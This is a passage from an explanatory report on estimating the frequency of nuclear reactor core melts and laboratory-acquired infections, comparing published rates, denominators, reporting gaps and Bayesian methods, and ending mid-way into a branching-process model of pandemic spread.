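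Analysts also disagree about how to count Fukushima. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts it as one accident because one earthquake and the tsunami that followed destroyed all three reactors. Raju counts three, since each reactor contributed its own years to the total years of operation. Counting the reactors separately brings the worldwide total to five, which is the right figure for estimating the average number of cores lost per reactor-year. The chance of another accident should be estimated from a total of three, with Fukushima counted once, because the Poisson formula treats events as independent.

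### How long reactors have run

Raju's total of 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012 comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Age Distribution* shows 417 reactors in operation in July 2026. Adding a little over 400 reactor-years for each year since 2012, the total should now be somewhat above 20,000. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives around 20,000 in *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. This round figure is good enough, because an error of a few hundred reactor-years would change the rate by only 1% or 2%.

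Such totals usually include the weeks when a reactor is shut down for refuelling or repairs. This is reasonable because the fuel still needs cooling then. In the events database of Wheatley and colleagues, about a quarter of the events that could have threatened a core happened while the reactor was starting up, shutting down or cold.

### The rate and its range

Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years give a rate of 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The 95% interval for the expected number of accidents runs from 0.62, where the probability of three or more is 2.5%, to 8.77, where the probability of three or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 20,000 gives a range for the rate of 0.3 to 4.4 in 10,000.

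Counting the five reactors that melted gives a rate of 2.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a range from 0.8 to 5.8. That range is too narrow, because the three melts at Fukushima were not independent. Counting reactors instead of accidents also raises forecasts. If 417 reactors run for ten more years, the rate based on three accidents implies a 47% chance of at least one more core melt, and the rate based on five reactors implies 65%.

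Siu and colleagues compile several estimates published after Fukushima, including two by Cochran, one by Kaiser, and one by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence. The table lists these with three others.

| Estimate | Events counted | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, 2012 | 3 accidents | not given by Siu and colleagues | 2 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | 4 reactors, without Three Mile Island | 14,500 | 2, lowered by judgement from 3 |
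| Rose and Sweeting | 4 accidents, including Chapelcross | 14,766 | 2.7 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, precursor study | 5 reactors | 15,000 | 3.3 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 reactors | 15,400 | 4 |
| Raju | 8 reactors | 15,247 | 5.2 |
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 reactors | 14,400 | 8 |

The known totals of reactor-years hardly vary, so nearly all of the fourfold spread comes from the choice of which events to count. Counting only a smaller group of reactors can produce more extreme rates. Cochran also divided the three Fukushima melts by 1,900 reactor-years at boiling-water reactors with either of two early types of containment, and got about 2 melts per 1,000 reactor-years. This inflates the rate because he chose the group after the accident, based on a feature of the reactors that had melted.

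Timing has a similar effect. Just before Fukushima, the record was two accidents in about 14,500 reactor-years, or a rate of 1.4 in 10,000. A week later the rate was 2.1 in 10,000. Most published estimates date from the years right after the accident, when the rate was near its peak.

### Testing the models

The record can test a PRA figure as well as replace it. Suppose that the world's reactors had an average core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000, the figure in the *Reactor Safety Study*. One accident would then be expected in 20,000 reactor-years, and the probability of three or more is

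P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−1) · (1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 8%

That is unlikely but not absurd. With an average of 1 in 100,000, the expected number is 0.2 and the probability of three or more is about 0.1%. The world's reactors have therefore almost certainly not been that safe on average. (Treating the five melts as independent would lower these probabilities to 0.4% and about 2 in a million, which overstates the evidence.)

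This result doesn't refute the *Reactor Safety Study*, which dealt with American plants. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in the roughly 3,840 reactor-years of US experience to 2013 was 17%, and one core melt occurred in that period.

The core-melt count also does not refute a PRA that covers only failures inside the plant. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that PRA specialists attribute much of the gap between models and experience to the limited scope of most studies. Fukushima began with an earthquake, so a fair test of such a PRA would leave it out. Doing so makes the discrepancy less extreme but still leaves two accidents, where an average of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year predicts 0.2 and gives a probability of about 2% for two or more.

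This kind of test is much stronger when the model and the record describe the same machines. Raju gives an example from aviation. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but the batteries did so twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

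Raju wants to reach a similar verdict on new reactors. He starts with a flat prior, which treats all rates up to some high limit as equally likely, and updates it with the record. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is below some small value r is approximately

P(rate < r) ≈ (rT)^(n+1) / (n+1)!

The manufacturer of the EPR, a French design, estimated a core damage rate of about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. From eight core damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, Raju calculates a probability of 5 in 10^24 that the true rate is that low. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises the probability to 3 in 10^18. He concludes with extremely high confidence that experience has disproved the industry's risk assessments.

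Most of that confidence comes from his assumptions. A flat prior gives almost no weight to very low rates, so even a perfect record over the same 15,247 reactor-years would have left the EPR figure with a probability of only 1%. And no EPR contributed to the accident count. Raju tries to meet this objection by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as experience grows, but he caps the total improvement at a factor of 50. Under that cap, the average rate over the whole period can be at most 12.5 times today's rate. The average he observed is about 740 times the EPR figure, so his model could hardly have accepted the figure. (He also misdates Three Mile Island and, in one table, Chernobyl, but only the version with improving safety uses the dates.)

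A more basic problem is that his count of large releases includes Three Mile Island. Fukushima released more than 200,000 times as much radioactive iodine, according to figures in Siu and colleagues.

His argument about national records is stronger. Indian officials had called their safety record impeccable, and one former head of the country's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of an accident at "1-in-infinity". India had 394 reactor-years without a major accident, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate as high as 7.6 in 1,000 per reactor-year, about 50 times the world rate from three accidents.

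Raju also argues from the behaviour of reactor suppliers. If the Russian reactors at Kudankulam had the claimed accident frequency of 1 in 10 million reactor-years, insuring a supplier against India's entire liability cap should cost only about 2,500 rupees per reactor-year. Suppliers still refused to accept liability, which he takes as a sign that they don't believe the figures. Their refusal is some evidence of this, but a company may also refuse to accept a tiny chance of a ruinous bill, especially if it fears that a future government would ignore the cap.

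### Whether the rate has fallen

If reactors have become safer, a rate averaged over 60 years overstates the present danger. The three large accidents are too few to show such an improvement. Two happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the 16,000 since, but even if the rate had never changed, at least two of the three would fall in the first fifth of the reactor-years about 10% of the time. Analysts therefore look at smaller events.

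Rose and Sweeting used two lists of accidents and incidents at power plants. In the longer one, Sovacool's list of about a hundred events, the probability of an event fell from 1 in 100 per reactor-year in 1963 to 4 in 1,000 in 2010. The shorter list, from *The Guardian*, had only 16 usable events, and a plot of its rate shows no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years.

For their 2015 study, Wheatley and colleagues compiled a larger dataset of 174 events from 1946 to 2014. It included accidents anywhere in the nuclear industry, from mines to power stations, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They measured each event in dollars, adding up costs such as repairs, clean-up, evacuation and lost electricity, and counting each death as $6 million. For events costing more than $20 million, they found that the rate had fallen steeply since the 1970s and then settled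 at 2 or 3 in 1,000 per plant-year, or about one event a year worldwide. They found no statistically significant decline after Chernobyl.

The sizes of the events changed too. The median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest events became more extreme. For the later period, the probability that an event costs more than x million dollars is roughly

P(cost > x) = (20/x)^0.55, for x above 20

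Under this formula, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the number of events only to 28% of its previous level. When the exponent is below 1, the average cost is infinite in theory, and in practice the worst event accounts for much of the total. Fukushima made up nearly 60% of all the damage in the dataset. The number of accidents can therefore fall without reducing expected damage.

The 2015 study combined the frequency and the sizes to forecast a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, Chernobyl within 27 and Fukushima within 50. For about 400 reactors, the Three Mile Island forecast works out to 1.7 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This is close to the 1.5 in 10,000 from counting accidents, although the forecast is based on cost rather than core damage.

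All these studies of smaller events depend on who reports the events. Rose and Sweeting found 54 US accidents where the rate elsewhere implied about 15, and could not tell whether the United States had more accidents or better records. In the 2018 events database, North America accounts for 29% of the reactor-years but 55% of the power-plant events relevant to core safety. Reporting has probably also become more complete over time, which would hide some of the improvement, so the evidence that the rate fell is stronger than the estimate of how much it fell.

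### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues wrote their guide partly to answer critics who had used the accident count to challenge the NRC's risk models. They mainly object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Cochran's group of boiling-water reactors, for example, includes plants that differ in their cooling systems, number of emergency generators and exposure to natural hazards. Siu and colleagues also reject using Chernobyl's record in place of an American reactor's.

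Plants have also changed over time. In the mid-1990s, PRA results for a fleet of 100 US reactors implied about a 1 in 100 chance per year of core damage somewhere in the country. More recent studies imply half that. Siu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to real improvements and partly to changes in the models. NRC staff used the same arguments when someone objected that the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had not based the plant's core damage frequency on direct experience.

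The regulator is right about decisions on a single plant, because a world average cannot show whether that plant needs another generator or a higher flood wall. The objection is weaker for an estimate of the whole fleet, where differences between plants average out. Wheatley and colleagues argue in their precursor study that most operating reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar dangers. About half of the reactors now running are at least 40 years old by the IAEA's figures, so they started up around the time of Chernobyl or earlier.

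Owners have refitted these plants, often in response to an accident. Such improvements are best at preventing a repeat of the same accident. The changes after Three Mile Island gave operators better training and instructions, but they didn't protect Fukushima from the tsunami. An analyst who leaves out old accidents because their causes have been fixed should therefore allow for causes that nobody has found yet. An analyst who drops Chernobyl from the count must also drop the operating years of reactors of its type from the denominator.

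### Using near misses

Near misses offer a way to get more information from recent years. When part of an accident sequence occurs, the analyst marks the failed equipment as failed in the plant's PRA model and calculates how likely core damage was from that point. The result is the conditional core damage probability. Adding these up over all recorded precursors gives an estimate of the core damage frequency:

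CDF ≈ (sum of conditional core damage probabilities) / (reactor-years)

Suppose a fleet has 36 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years and no core melts. Thirty of the precursors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, five had a 1 in 1,000 chance and one had a 1 in 100 chance. These probabilities add up to 0.003 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.018, with more than half of the total coming from the last event. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives an estimate of 18 in a million per reactor-year.

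Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor station about 10 km south of Fukushima Daiichi, shows the value of precursor analysis. The same tsunami flooded both stations, but one of Daini's outside power lines survived, and its operators saved all four reactors. Daini therefore adds nothing to a plain count of core melts, but a precursor analysis counts it as a large fraction of an accident.

Wheatley and colleagues applied the method to US data and found that the core damage frequency fell by about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island. The NRC had estimated 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979. For recent years, the precursors support PRA estimates below 1 in 10,000, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 at well-protected plants. In a 2015 study, two of the same researchers had written that statistical studies almost universally found PRA to understate the risk dramatically. A plant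 employee co-wrote the later study, but there is a good reason for its different conclusion, which is that it separates the years after Three Mile Island from the years before.

Outside the United States, the evidence is much rougher. Few regulators publish conditional probabilities, so the team inferred them from scores on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. A near miss can score at most 3, even if it had a more than 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The team's rough estimates are around 1 in 10,000 for northern and western Europe (with Canada) since Three Mile Island, similar to the United States, and around 5 in 10,000 for Eastern Europe over its whole nuclear history, even excluding Chernobyl.

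Precursor estimates are also not independent of PRA, because their conditional probabilities come from the same kind of model. If the model omits a way for the remaining safeguards to fail, a near miss will look safer than it was. Agreement between the two methods therefore supports PRA less strongly than agreement with a count of actual melts would.

An analyst can also overcount by raising the scores of events in which equipment failed without lowering the scores of those in which it worked. At the invented plant with two diesel generators that fail independently, the true rate was two core melts per million reactor-years, and outside power fails 50,000 times in that period. If the analyst gives every outage the same 4 in 100,000 chance of core damage, the sum is correctly 2. If the analyst raises the score to 1 in 10 when both generators failed and to 2 in 1,000 when one did, but leaves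 it at 4 in 100,000 instead of zero when both worked, the sum is nearly 8. Wheatley and colleagues warn of this overcounting, using the example of Three Mile Island, which the NRC scores as a certain core melt although the stuck valve might have closed.

### Combining a model with the count

Bayesian updating lets an analyst use a PRA result and the accident record together. A convenient prior for the rate is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/β. After R accidents in T reactor-years, the updated mean is

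mean = (α + R) / (β + T)

The prior works as if the analyst had already seen α accidents in β reactor-years. Suppose a model gives 1 in 20,000 and the analyst isn't very sure of it. Setting α to 0.5, as Siu and colleagues do in one of their priors, makes β equal to 10,000. This prior is very broad, with a 95% range from about 1 in 20 million to 2.5 in 10,000. Adding three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years gives

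(0.5 + 3) / (10,000 + 20,000) = 1.2 in 10,000

The new 95% range is 0.3 to 2.7 in 10,000. The updated mean is between the model's 0.5 and the record's 1.5. It is closer to the record's because the record has twice as many reactor-years as the prior.

The NRC objects to giving every past reactor-year full weight, as this calculation does. One compromise is to give the record partial weight. At a weight of one-tenth, the three accidents count as 0.3 accidents in 2,000 reactor-years. The table shows the updated mean for three model results, all with α set to 0.5.

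| Model result, per million reactor-years | Record at one-tenth weight | Record at full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67 | 117 |
| 10 | 15 | 50 |
| 0.7, close to the EPR figure | 1.1 | 4.8 |

The record changes the lowest model figure most in relative terms, raising it sevenfold at full weight, to about 5 in a million. The estimate stays low because a prior with a mean of 0.7 in a million and α at 0.5 is equivalent to more than 700,000 reactor-years of experience, about 35 times what the world has. An analyst who doubts that a design study deserves so much credit can use a smaller α. With α at 0.05, β falls to about 71,000, and the record at full weight raises the estimate to 33 in a million. Both priors have the same mean, so the sevenfold difference between the two estimates comes entirely from how much the analyst trusts the model.

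## Counting infections against laboratory-years

Analysts of reactor accidents disagree mainly about which accidents to count. Analysts of laboratory accidents also disagree about the number of laboratories, because nobody has a reliable count. But they have more events to work with, since workers catch the microbes they handle far more often than reactor cores melt. Estimates of the escape rate therefore often start from laboratory-acquired infections (LAIs).

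### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

The United States keeps a list of select agents, microbes and toxins that could severely threaten health, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Every organisation registered to hold them must report any possible theft, loss or release, according to *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (HHS OIG, 2018), a study by the health department's inspector general. A "release" includes a worker's possible exposure as well as a leak past the equipment that should contain the microbe, so a release report may describe a spill that harmed nobody.

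Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed the 727 reports they received from 2004 to 2010. *Pathogen Security* recounts that 88 concerned losses and 639 releases. The releases led to 11 laboratory-acquired infections (LAIs). CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) lists six with Brucella bacteria, four with the bacterium that causes tularaemia and one with a soil fungus. None of the 11 workers died or infected anyone else. The lack of further infections is only limited reassurance, because these diseases hardly ever pass from person to person, whereas influenza does so easily.

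Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, turned the CDC's review into a rate. They counted four infections in BSL-3 laboratories that had gone undetected or unreported. An average of 292 laboratories were registered over the seven years, so

4 / (292 × 7) = 4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2% per laboratory-year.

They call this the probability of an escape, reasoning that a worker with an undetected infection carries the microbe out of the building. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) uses the same figure but calls it the probability of an infection. "Infection" is the safer word, because a worker who goes home with brucellosis has almost no chance of spreading it.

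The estimated rate is uncertain because it is based on only four events. The Poisson method used for core melts gives a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year.

### Which laboratories to count

All four infections happened in BSL-3 laboratories, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at BSL-2 and BSL-4. Klotz and Sylvester asked the CDC for the number of BSL-3 laboratories and did not get it. Both pairs of researchers therefore regard the 0.2% rate as an underestimate. If only half of the registered laboratories worked at BSL-3, the true rate would be about 0.4%.

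Another mismatch biases the rate in the opposite direction. The 292 "laboratories" are registered organisations, and one university or company can have several laboratories. The National Academies put the number of individual laboratories registered with the CDC at 1,495 in 2010, or about five per organisation. They warn that this is only a rough guide to the number of BSL-3 laboratories, since staff can handle some select agents at BSL-2, and some microbes that require BSL-3 are not select agents.

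*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites a count of 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in the United States in 2008. Many of them may have held no select agents, in which case the CDC's count would not include their infections. The table divides the same four infections by each of these denominators. The last two rows assume that a single year's count held for all seven years.

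| Denominator | Laboratory-years, 2004 to 2010 | Rate per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| 292 registered organisations, all biosafety levels | 2,044 | 0.20% |
| Half of those organisations (an invented share for BSL-3) | 1,022 | 0.39% |
| 1,495 registered laboratories, all biosafety levels | 10,465 | 0.04% |
| 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories, with or without select agents | 9,534 | 0.04% |

The rates differ tenfold, about as much as the two ends of the statistical interval, and more years of data would not close the gap between the rates without a better count of laboratories. Dividing all 11 infections by all 2,044 organisation-years avoids the first mismatch and gives 0.5% per organisation-year, but this rate is for select-agent work at any biosafety level, not for BSL-3 specifically.

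The number of laboratories worldwide is even less certain. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, found no comprehensive international registry. One survey they cite identified 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. Even for BSL-4 laboratories, which are few and conspicuous, the worldwide totals they cite range from 43 to 110. The official and private counts they found of BSL-4 laboratories in the United States in about 2008 ranged from 5 to 12, partly because some lists include laboratories under construction.

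### Infections per worker

Counting hours of work avoids having to define what counts as one laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby base their second estimate on the BSL-3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a US government research institute. From 1982 to 2003, its staff had three accidental infections in 634,500 person-hours. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, that is 317 worker-years, and the rate is 0.95% per full-time worker-year (95% interval 0.2% to 2.8%).

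The NIAID figure looks five times as high as the select-agent figure, but the two have different units. To convert one into the other, an analyst needs to know how many people work in the laboratory:

rate per laboratory-year ≈ rate per worker-year × number of full-time workers

If a laboratory has five full-time workers, the NIAID rate implies about 5% per laboratory-year, which is 25 times the select-agent figure. If it has one person working one day a week, the rate implies 0.2%, which matches the select-agent figure. Without staffing figures, nobody can tell whether the two records conflict.

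The CDC also gave a rate per worker. About 10,000 people a year were approved to work with select agents, so 11 infections in seven years come to 1.6 per 10,000 authorised workers per year. The NIAID rate is 60 times higher. Much of the gap could arise because NIAID counted hours of work, whereas the CDC counted everyone with approval, including people who may seldom have entered a containment laboratory. If the risk per hour were the same in both groups, the average authorised worker would have spent only 33 hours a year in containment. At the lower end of the NIAID interval, the figure rises to about 160 hours, which is more plausible. The rest of the gap could come from missed infections, safer practice since the 1980s or differences between the microbes.

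CDC officials compared their figure for laboratory infections with the rate of occupational illness in scientific research and development, which was 16 to 22 cases per 10,000 workers in the late 2000s, and concluded that the laboratory infection rate was low. The comparison is uneven because it compares infections from one list of microbes with work-related illness of every kind.

Some institutes count entries into the laboratory instead. The US Army's infectious disease institute, USAMRIID, recorded 51,642 entries into its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in 2010 and no illnesses. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk of illness is about 6 in 100,000 per entry. A worker who enters 200 times a year could face an annual risk of up to 1.2%, so this record doesn't contradict the NIAID rate.

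### Klotz's later estimates

Lynn Klotz later extended the count to 2003–2017 in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*. He first had to decide from brief official descriptions which infections had gone undetected or unreported, and classed 10 as clear cases and 4 as possible ones. Over 4,067 organisation-years, that gives 0.25% to 0.34% per organisation-year, close to the earlier 0.2%. The denominator still includes organisations that do no BSL-3 work.

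The count depends heavily on his judgement. Up to 2010, his new table has six clear cases and three possible ones, while his paper with Sylvester had four for nearly the same years. Three of the six came from a single release in a BSL-2 laboratory, and he included them because the work should have been done at BSL-3. The table and its caption name different bacteria for this release. The ten clear infections come from seven releases. Counting each release once, like the accident at Fukushima, gives a rate of 0.17%.

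Officials and Klotz also give different accounts of 2015. Klotz lists three infections, two with the bacterium that causes Q fever and one with Brucella. In Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016), the acting head of the CDC's select-agent division says that no potential exposure that year resulted in illness, death or transmission. Both accounts could be right if blood tests revealed infections that never made anyone ill. In that case, counting illnesses would give a lower rate than counting infections.

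Klotz's second source gives a much higher rate. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires laboratories to report incidents with genetically modified microbes, and Klotz obtained the reports for 2004 to 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. Among 187 incidents at 58 organisations with BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories, he found 13 undetected or unreported infections.

Reporting had been sporadic, so Klotz had to guess the number of organisation-years. He first assumed that each organisation reported everything from the year of its first report onwards, so one that first reported in 2010 would contribute eight years. On that assumption, the 58 organisations contributed 458 years in total, which gives a rate of 2.8% per organisation-year. Alternatively, he assumed, more cautiously, that all 58 had worked throughout the 14 years and had no infections before their first reports. That gives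 812 organisation-years and a rate of 1.6%.

Klotz could not explain why these rates are about five to ten times those from the select-agent reports. He suggests that workers may take less care with milder microbes, and that select-agent laboratories may be more diligent because the FBI helps enforce their rules. Four of the 13 infections were latent tuberculosis, which a worker can't pass on unless it becomes active. Excluding them lowers the range to 1.1–2.0%.

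A larger flaw in his method, which remains in his cautious version, is that the denominator includes only organisations that have reported an incident. It leaves out any that worked for 14 years without an incident to report. If another 58 organisations did similar work without an incident, the lower estimate would fall from 1.6% to 0.8%. The NIH figure is better read as a rate for organisations known to have had incidents than as a rate for all BSL-3 laboratories.

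The forecast depends heavily on the source of the infection rate. Klotz identified 14 organisations that had created or studied flu viruses of the most worrying kinds. The select-agent rates give a 16% to 21% chance of at least one undetected or unreported infection at these organisations over five years, and the NIH rates give 68% to 87%. The 0.04% rate for individual laboratories would give about 3%, assuming one laboratory in each organisation.

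The NIH files also show how often the cause of an infection stays unknown. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz 2019) covers 128 incident reports, 67% of which it attributes to human error, and 11 relevant infections. Investigators had confirmed the cause of only three of these infections, and neither the workers nor the officials knew how the other eight had happened. A count includes such infections, but a PRA that starts from known spills and needle-sticks would miss them.

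### Worldwide reviews

Several researchers have compiled lists of accidents from published reports around the world. Manheim and Lewis, in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, included events connected with research or biological weapons and left out infections that health workers caught from patients. They found that none of the many earlier lists was complete. One reason is that the case studies behind the lists depend on laboratories to report their own accidents.

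A later review by Blacksell and colleagues covered 2000 to 2021. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, the reviewers found 309 incidents involving 51 pathogens, including LAIs and escapes. Eight of the incidents were fatal. The reviewers linked 69% of the 309 incidents to procedural errors by staff.

Neither collection gives a rate, because nobody knows how many laboratory-years it covers. The count of infections is also far too low. The 309 incidents average 14 a year for the whole world. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports 36 infected people from 2016 to 2024, or four a year, in Canada, which has a national reporting system. That figure includes suspected infections and infections found only by a blood test. Even so, it seems very unlikely that Canada has more than a quarter of the world's laboratory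 infections, so most infections elsewhere probably never reach a journal.

Asking laboratories directly finds more cases. In 1949 Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and learned of 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. Their survey predates modern containment and can't be used to estimate today's rate, but it counted over four times as many infections as there were incidents in the worldwide review of 22 recent years.

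### Infections that nobody reports

Official systems have gaps too. Reports to the CDC rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, but the officials who reviewed them thought that better awareness of the rules was the likely reason, so the increase doesn't show that laboratories became more dangerous. A change in what counts as an incident can also raise the count. At USAMRIID, incidents per entry to the BSL-4 laboratories rose almost fivefold between 2010 and 2011, after the institute began to record pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves.

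For the same reason, a clean record can be a bad sign. The inspector general's office looked into reporting because of concern that organisations with no reports for several years might be failing to report, and might pose more risk than those that report regularly.

Many laboratories fall outside the reporting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that the select-agent rules are the only overarching US laboratory safety rules with enforceable legal penalties. They cover only certain agents, and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis is not one of them. Federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research.

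If an analyst can estimate what share of infections get reported, the correction is simple:

true rate ≈ reported rate / share of infections reported

If laboratories report one infection in three, a reported rate of 0.2% implies an actual rate of 0.6%, but nobody has measured what share they report. Tran and colleagues write that they cannot determine the extent of under-reporting in Canada, even though the law requires every licensed laboratory there to report exposures.

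Their data do suggest one reason for it. The route of exposure was unknown for 11 of the 36 infected people, or 31%, but for only 10% of those exposed but not infected. The infected people were also more likely to see a doctor more than a week after exposure. Some workers apparently learned of an accident only when they fell ill, and someone whose illness was mild or looked like ordinary flu might never learn of it.

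A count of infected workers also misses microbes that leave by other routes. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged waste pipe at a British high-containment site and caused an outbreak. Expired disinfectant led to an airborne release of Brucella in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, and the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases by November 2020. Laboratories can also ship live microbes they believe are dead. Klotz cites a US Defense Department laboratory that sent live anthrax bacteria to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years. He found that nobody routinely collected data on such failures, so he left them out of his escape rate.

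### The SARS escapes as a check

The SARS escapes provide a check on the 0.2% figure because they were unusually hard to overlook. After the 2003 outbreak, doctors and health officials were watching for new cases, whereas they can easily mistake a single case of brucellosis for another illness.

Garbuglia and colleagues list six SARS escapes, counting each infected person as one. One was at a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four at the same BSL-3 laboratory in China. They date all six to 2003, but Klotz quotes a US Government Accountability Office report that dates the spread from the Chinese laboratory to 2004. Two researchers there worked with virus samples that colleagues had not fully inactivated, and passed SARS on to others, one of whom died. In Singapore, the SARS virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus in a laboratory with poor record-keeping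 and poorly trained staff.

Klotz and Sylvester consider 0.2% consistent with the SARS escapes, but their article doesn't give the number of laboratories that held the virus. If each laboratory is counted once, there were three escapes. At 0.2% per laboratory-year, three escapes would take 1,500 laboratory-years on average, or about 750 laboratories working with the virus throughout 2003 and 2004. Allowing for chance, as few as 155 laboratories would be consistent with that rate. They would provide 310 laboratory-years, in which 0.62 escapes would be expected, and 0.62 is the lower 95% confidence limit for three events.

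If only 50 laboratories held the virus, the observed rate was 3% per laboratory-year. At a true rate of 0.2%, the probability of three or more events would have been only about 0.1%. Unless SARS research was very widespread, this suggests that 0.2% was too low for that work in those years.

Applying 3% to all BSL-3 laboratories would be a mistake. SARS draws attention because it escaped, and including viruses that never escaped would lower the average. SARS was also new, and laboratories had started working on it in a hurry. Still, the check is evidence against any claim that more dangerous microbes always receive enough extra care to keep their escape rate below the average.

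### The rate from recent reports

The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the US rules, received 215 release reports in 2023. One worker fell ill and did not infect anyone else. That year 8,599 people held an active security clearance, so the rate was 1.2 illnesses per 10,000 authorised people, close to the 1.6 infections per 10,000 for 2004 to 2010. Klotz gives 263 registered organisations for 2017. If the number in 2023 was similar, the rate was about 0.4% per organisation-year, but a single case is compatible with anything from 0.01% to 2%.

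Other recent years look similar. A federal report published by the campaign group Judicial Watch lists 193 release reports and no illnesses for 2018. The Federal Select Agent Program states in its key statistics for 2024 that no incident caused a significant risk to public health or agriculture. That wording does not rule out an infected worker who passed the disease to nobody.

Canada's system is broader, covering every licensed laboratory that handles microbes in risk groups 2 to 4, a grading that roughly parallels the biosafety levels. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 exposure incidents that affected 132 people in 2024. One incident led to a confirmed infection and two led to suspected infections. With 1,052 active licences, the infection rate was 0.1% per licence-year, or 0.3% including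 the suspected cases.

Pooling several years gives a steadier figure, but the number of licence-years has to be calculated from the incident counts and the average incident rate. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* reports 361 exposure incidents for 2016 to 2022, and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 63 for 2023. The average rate over those eight years was 55.5 incidents per 1,000 licences, so the 424 incidents imply about 7,600 licence-years. Adding 2024 brings the total to about 8,700, which makes the 36 infected people a rate of about 0.4% per licence-year.

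This rate is close to the US rates per organisation, but the agreement means little. Only 71 of the 1,052 Canadian licences in 2024 were for risk group 3 and two were for risk group 4, so the 0.4% mostly reflects work with less dangerous microbes such as Staphylococcus. Licences may also cover different numbers of people or rooms, and the agency does not collect workforce figures.

An analyst also cannot obtain a BSL-3 rate by dividing the infections from risk group 3 by the 71 licences, because that would count accidents that happened outside BSL-3 laboratories. Risk group 3 microbes made up 27 of the 75 known microbes in the 2024 exposures, far more than their share of licences. Accidents often happened when staff opened a culture plate on an ordinary bench without knowing that it held a dangerous microbe. The US reports include such accidents too, since about half of those from 2004 to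 2010 came from unregistered laboratories, mainly diagnostic ones.

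## From one infected worker to a pandemic

A laboratory infection is most dangerous to the public when the microbe is a potential pandemic pathogen, which means one likely to be both virulent and readily transmissible among people, and against which the population has little immunity. To estimate the risk from work on such microbes, analysts multiply the infection rate by the chance that one infected worker starts an outbreak nobody can stop:

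pandemics per laboratory-year ≈ infections per laboratory-year × P(one infection spreads without control)

The historical record contains too few cases to estimate this second factor. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cite the H1N1 influenza strain that circulated from 1977 to 2009 as the likely product of a laboratory accident, but one case is not enough to calculate a rate. Analysts therefore calculate the chance of spread from what they know about how diseases pass between people.

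### The branching-process equation

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. If R is 2, cases double on average with each generation of infection. But the first case may by chance infect nobody, which ends the outbreak. A branching process models this early phase as a family tree in which each case independently infects a random number of others.

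Let q be the probability that the tree from one case eventually dies out. If that case infects j people, all j of their trees must die out too, which has probability q^j. Averaging over the possible values of j gives

q = P(0) + P(1)·q + P(2)·q² + P(3)·q³ + …

where P(j) is the probability that a case infects exactly j others. The value q = 1 always solves this equation, but the correct answer is the smallest solution that is not negative, as *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* explains. When R is 1 or less, 1 is the only solution, so every outbreak dies out.

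If all cases are equally infectious, j follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, and the equation becomes

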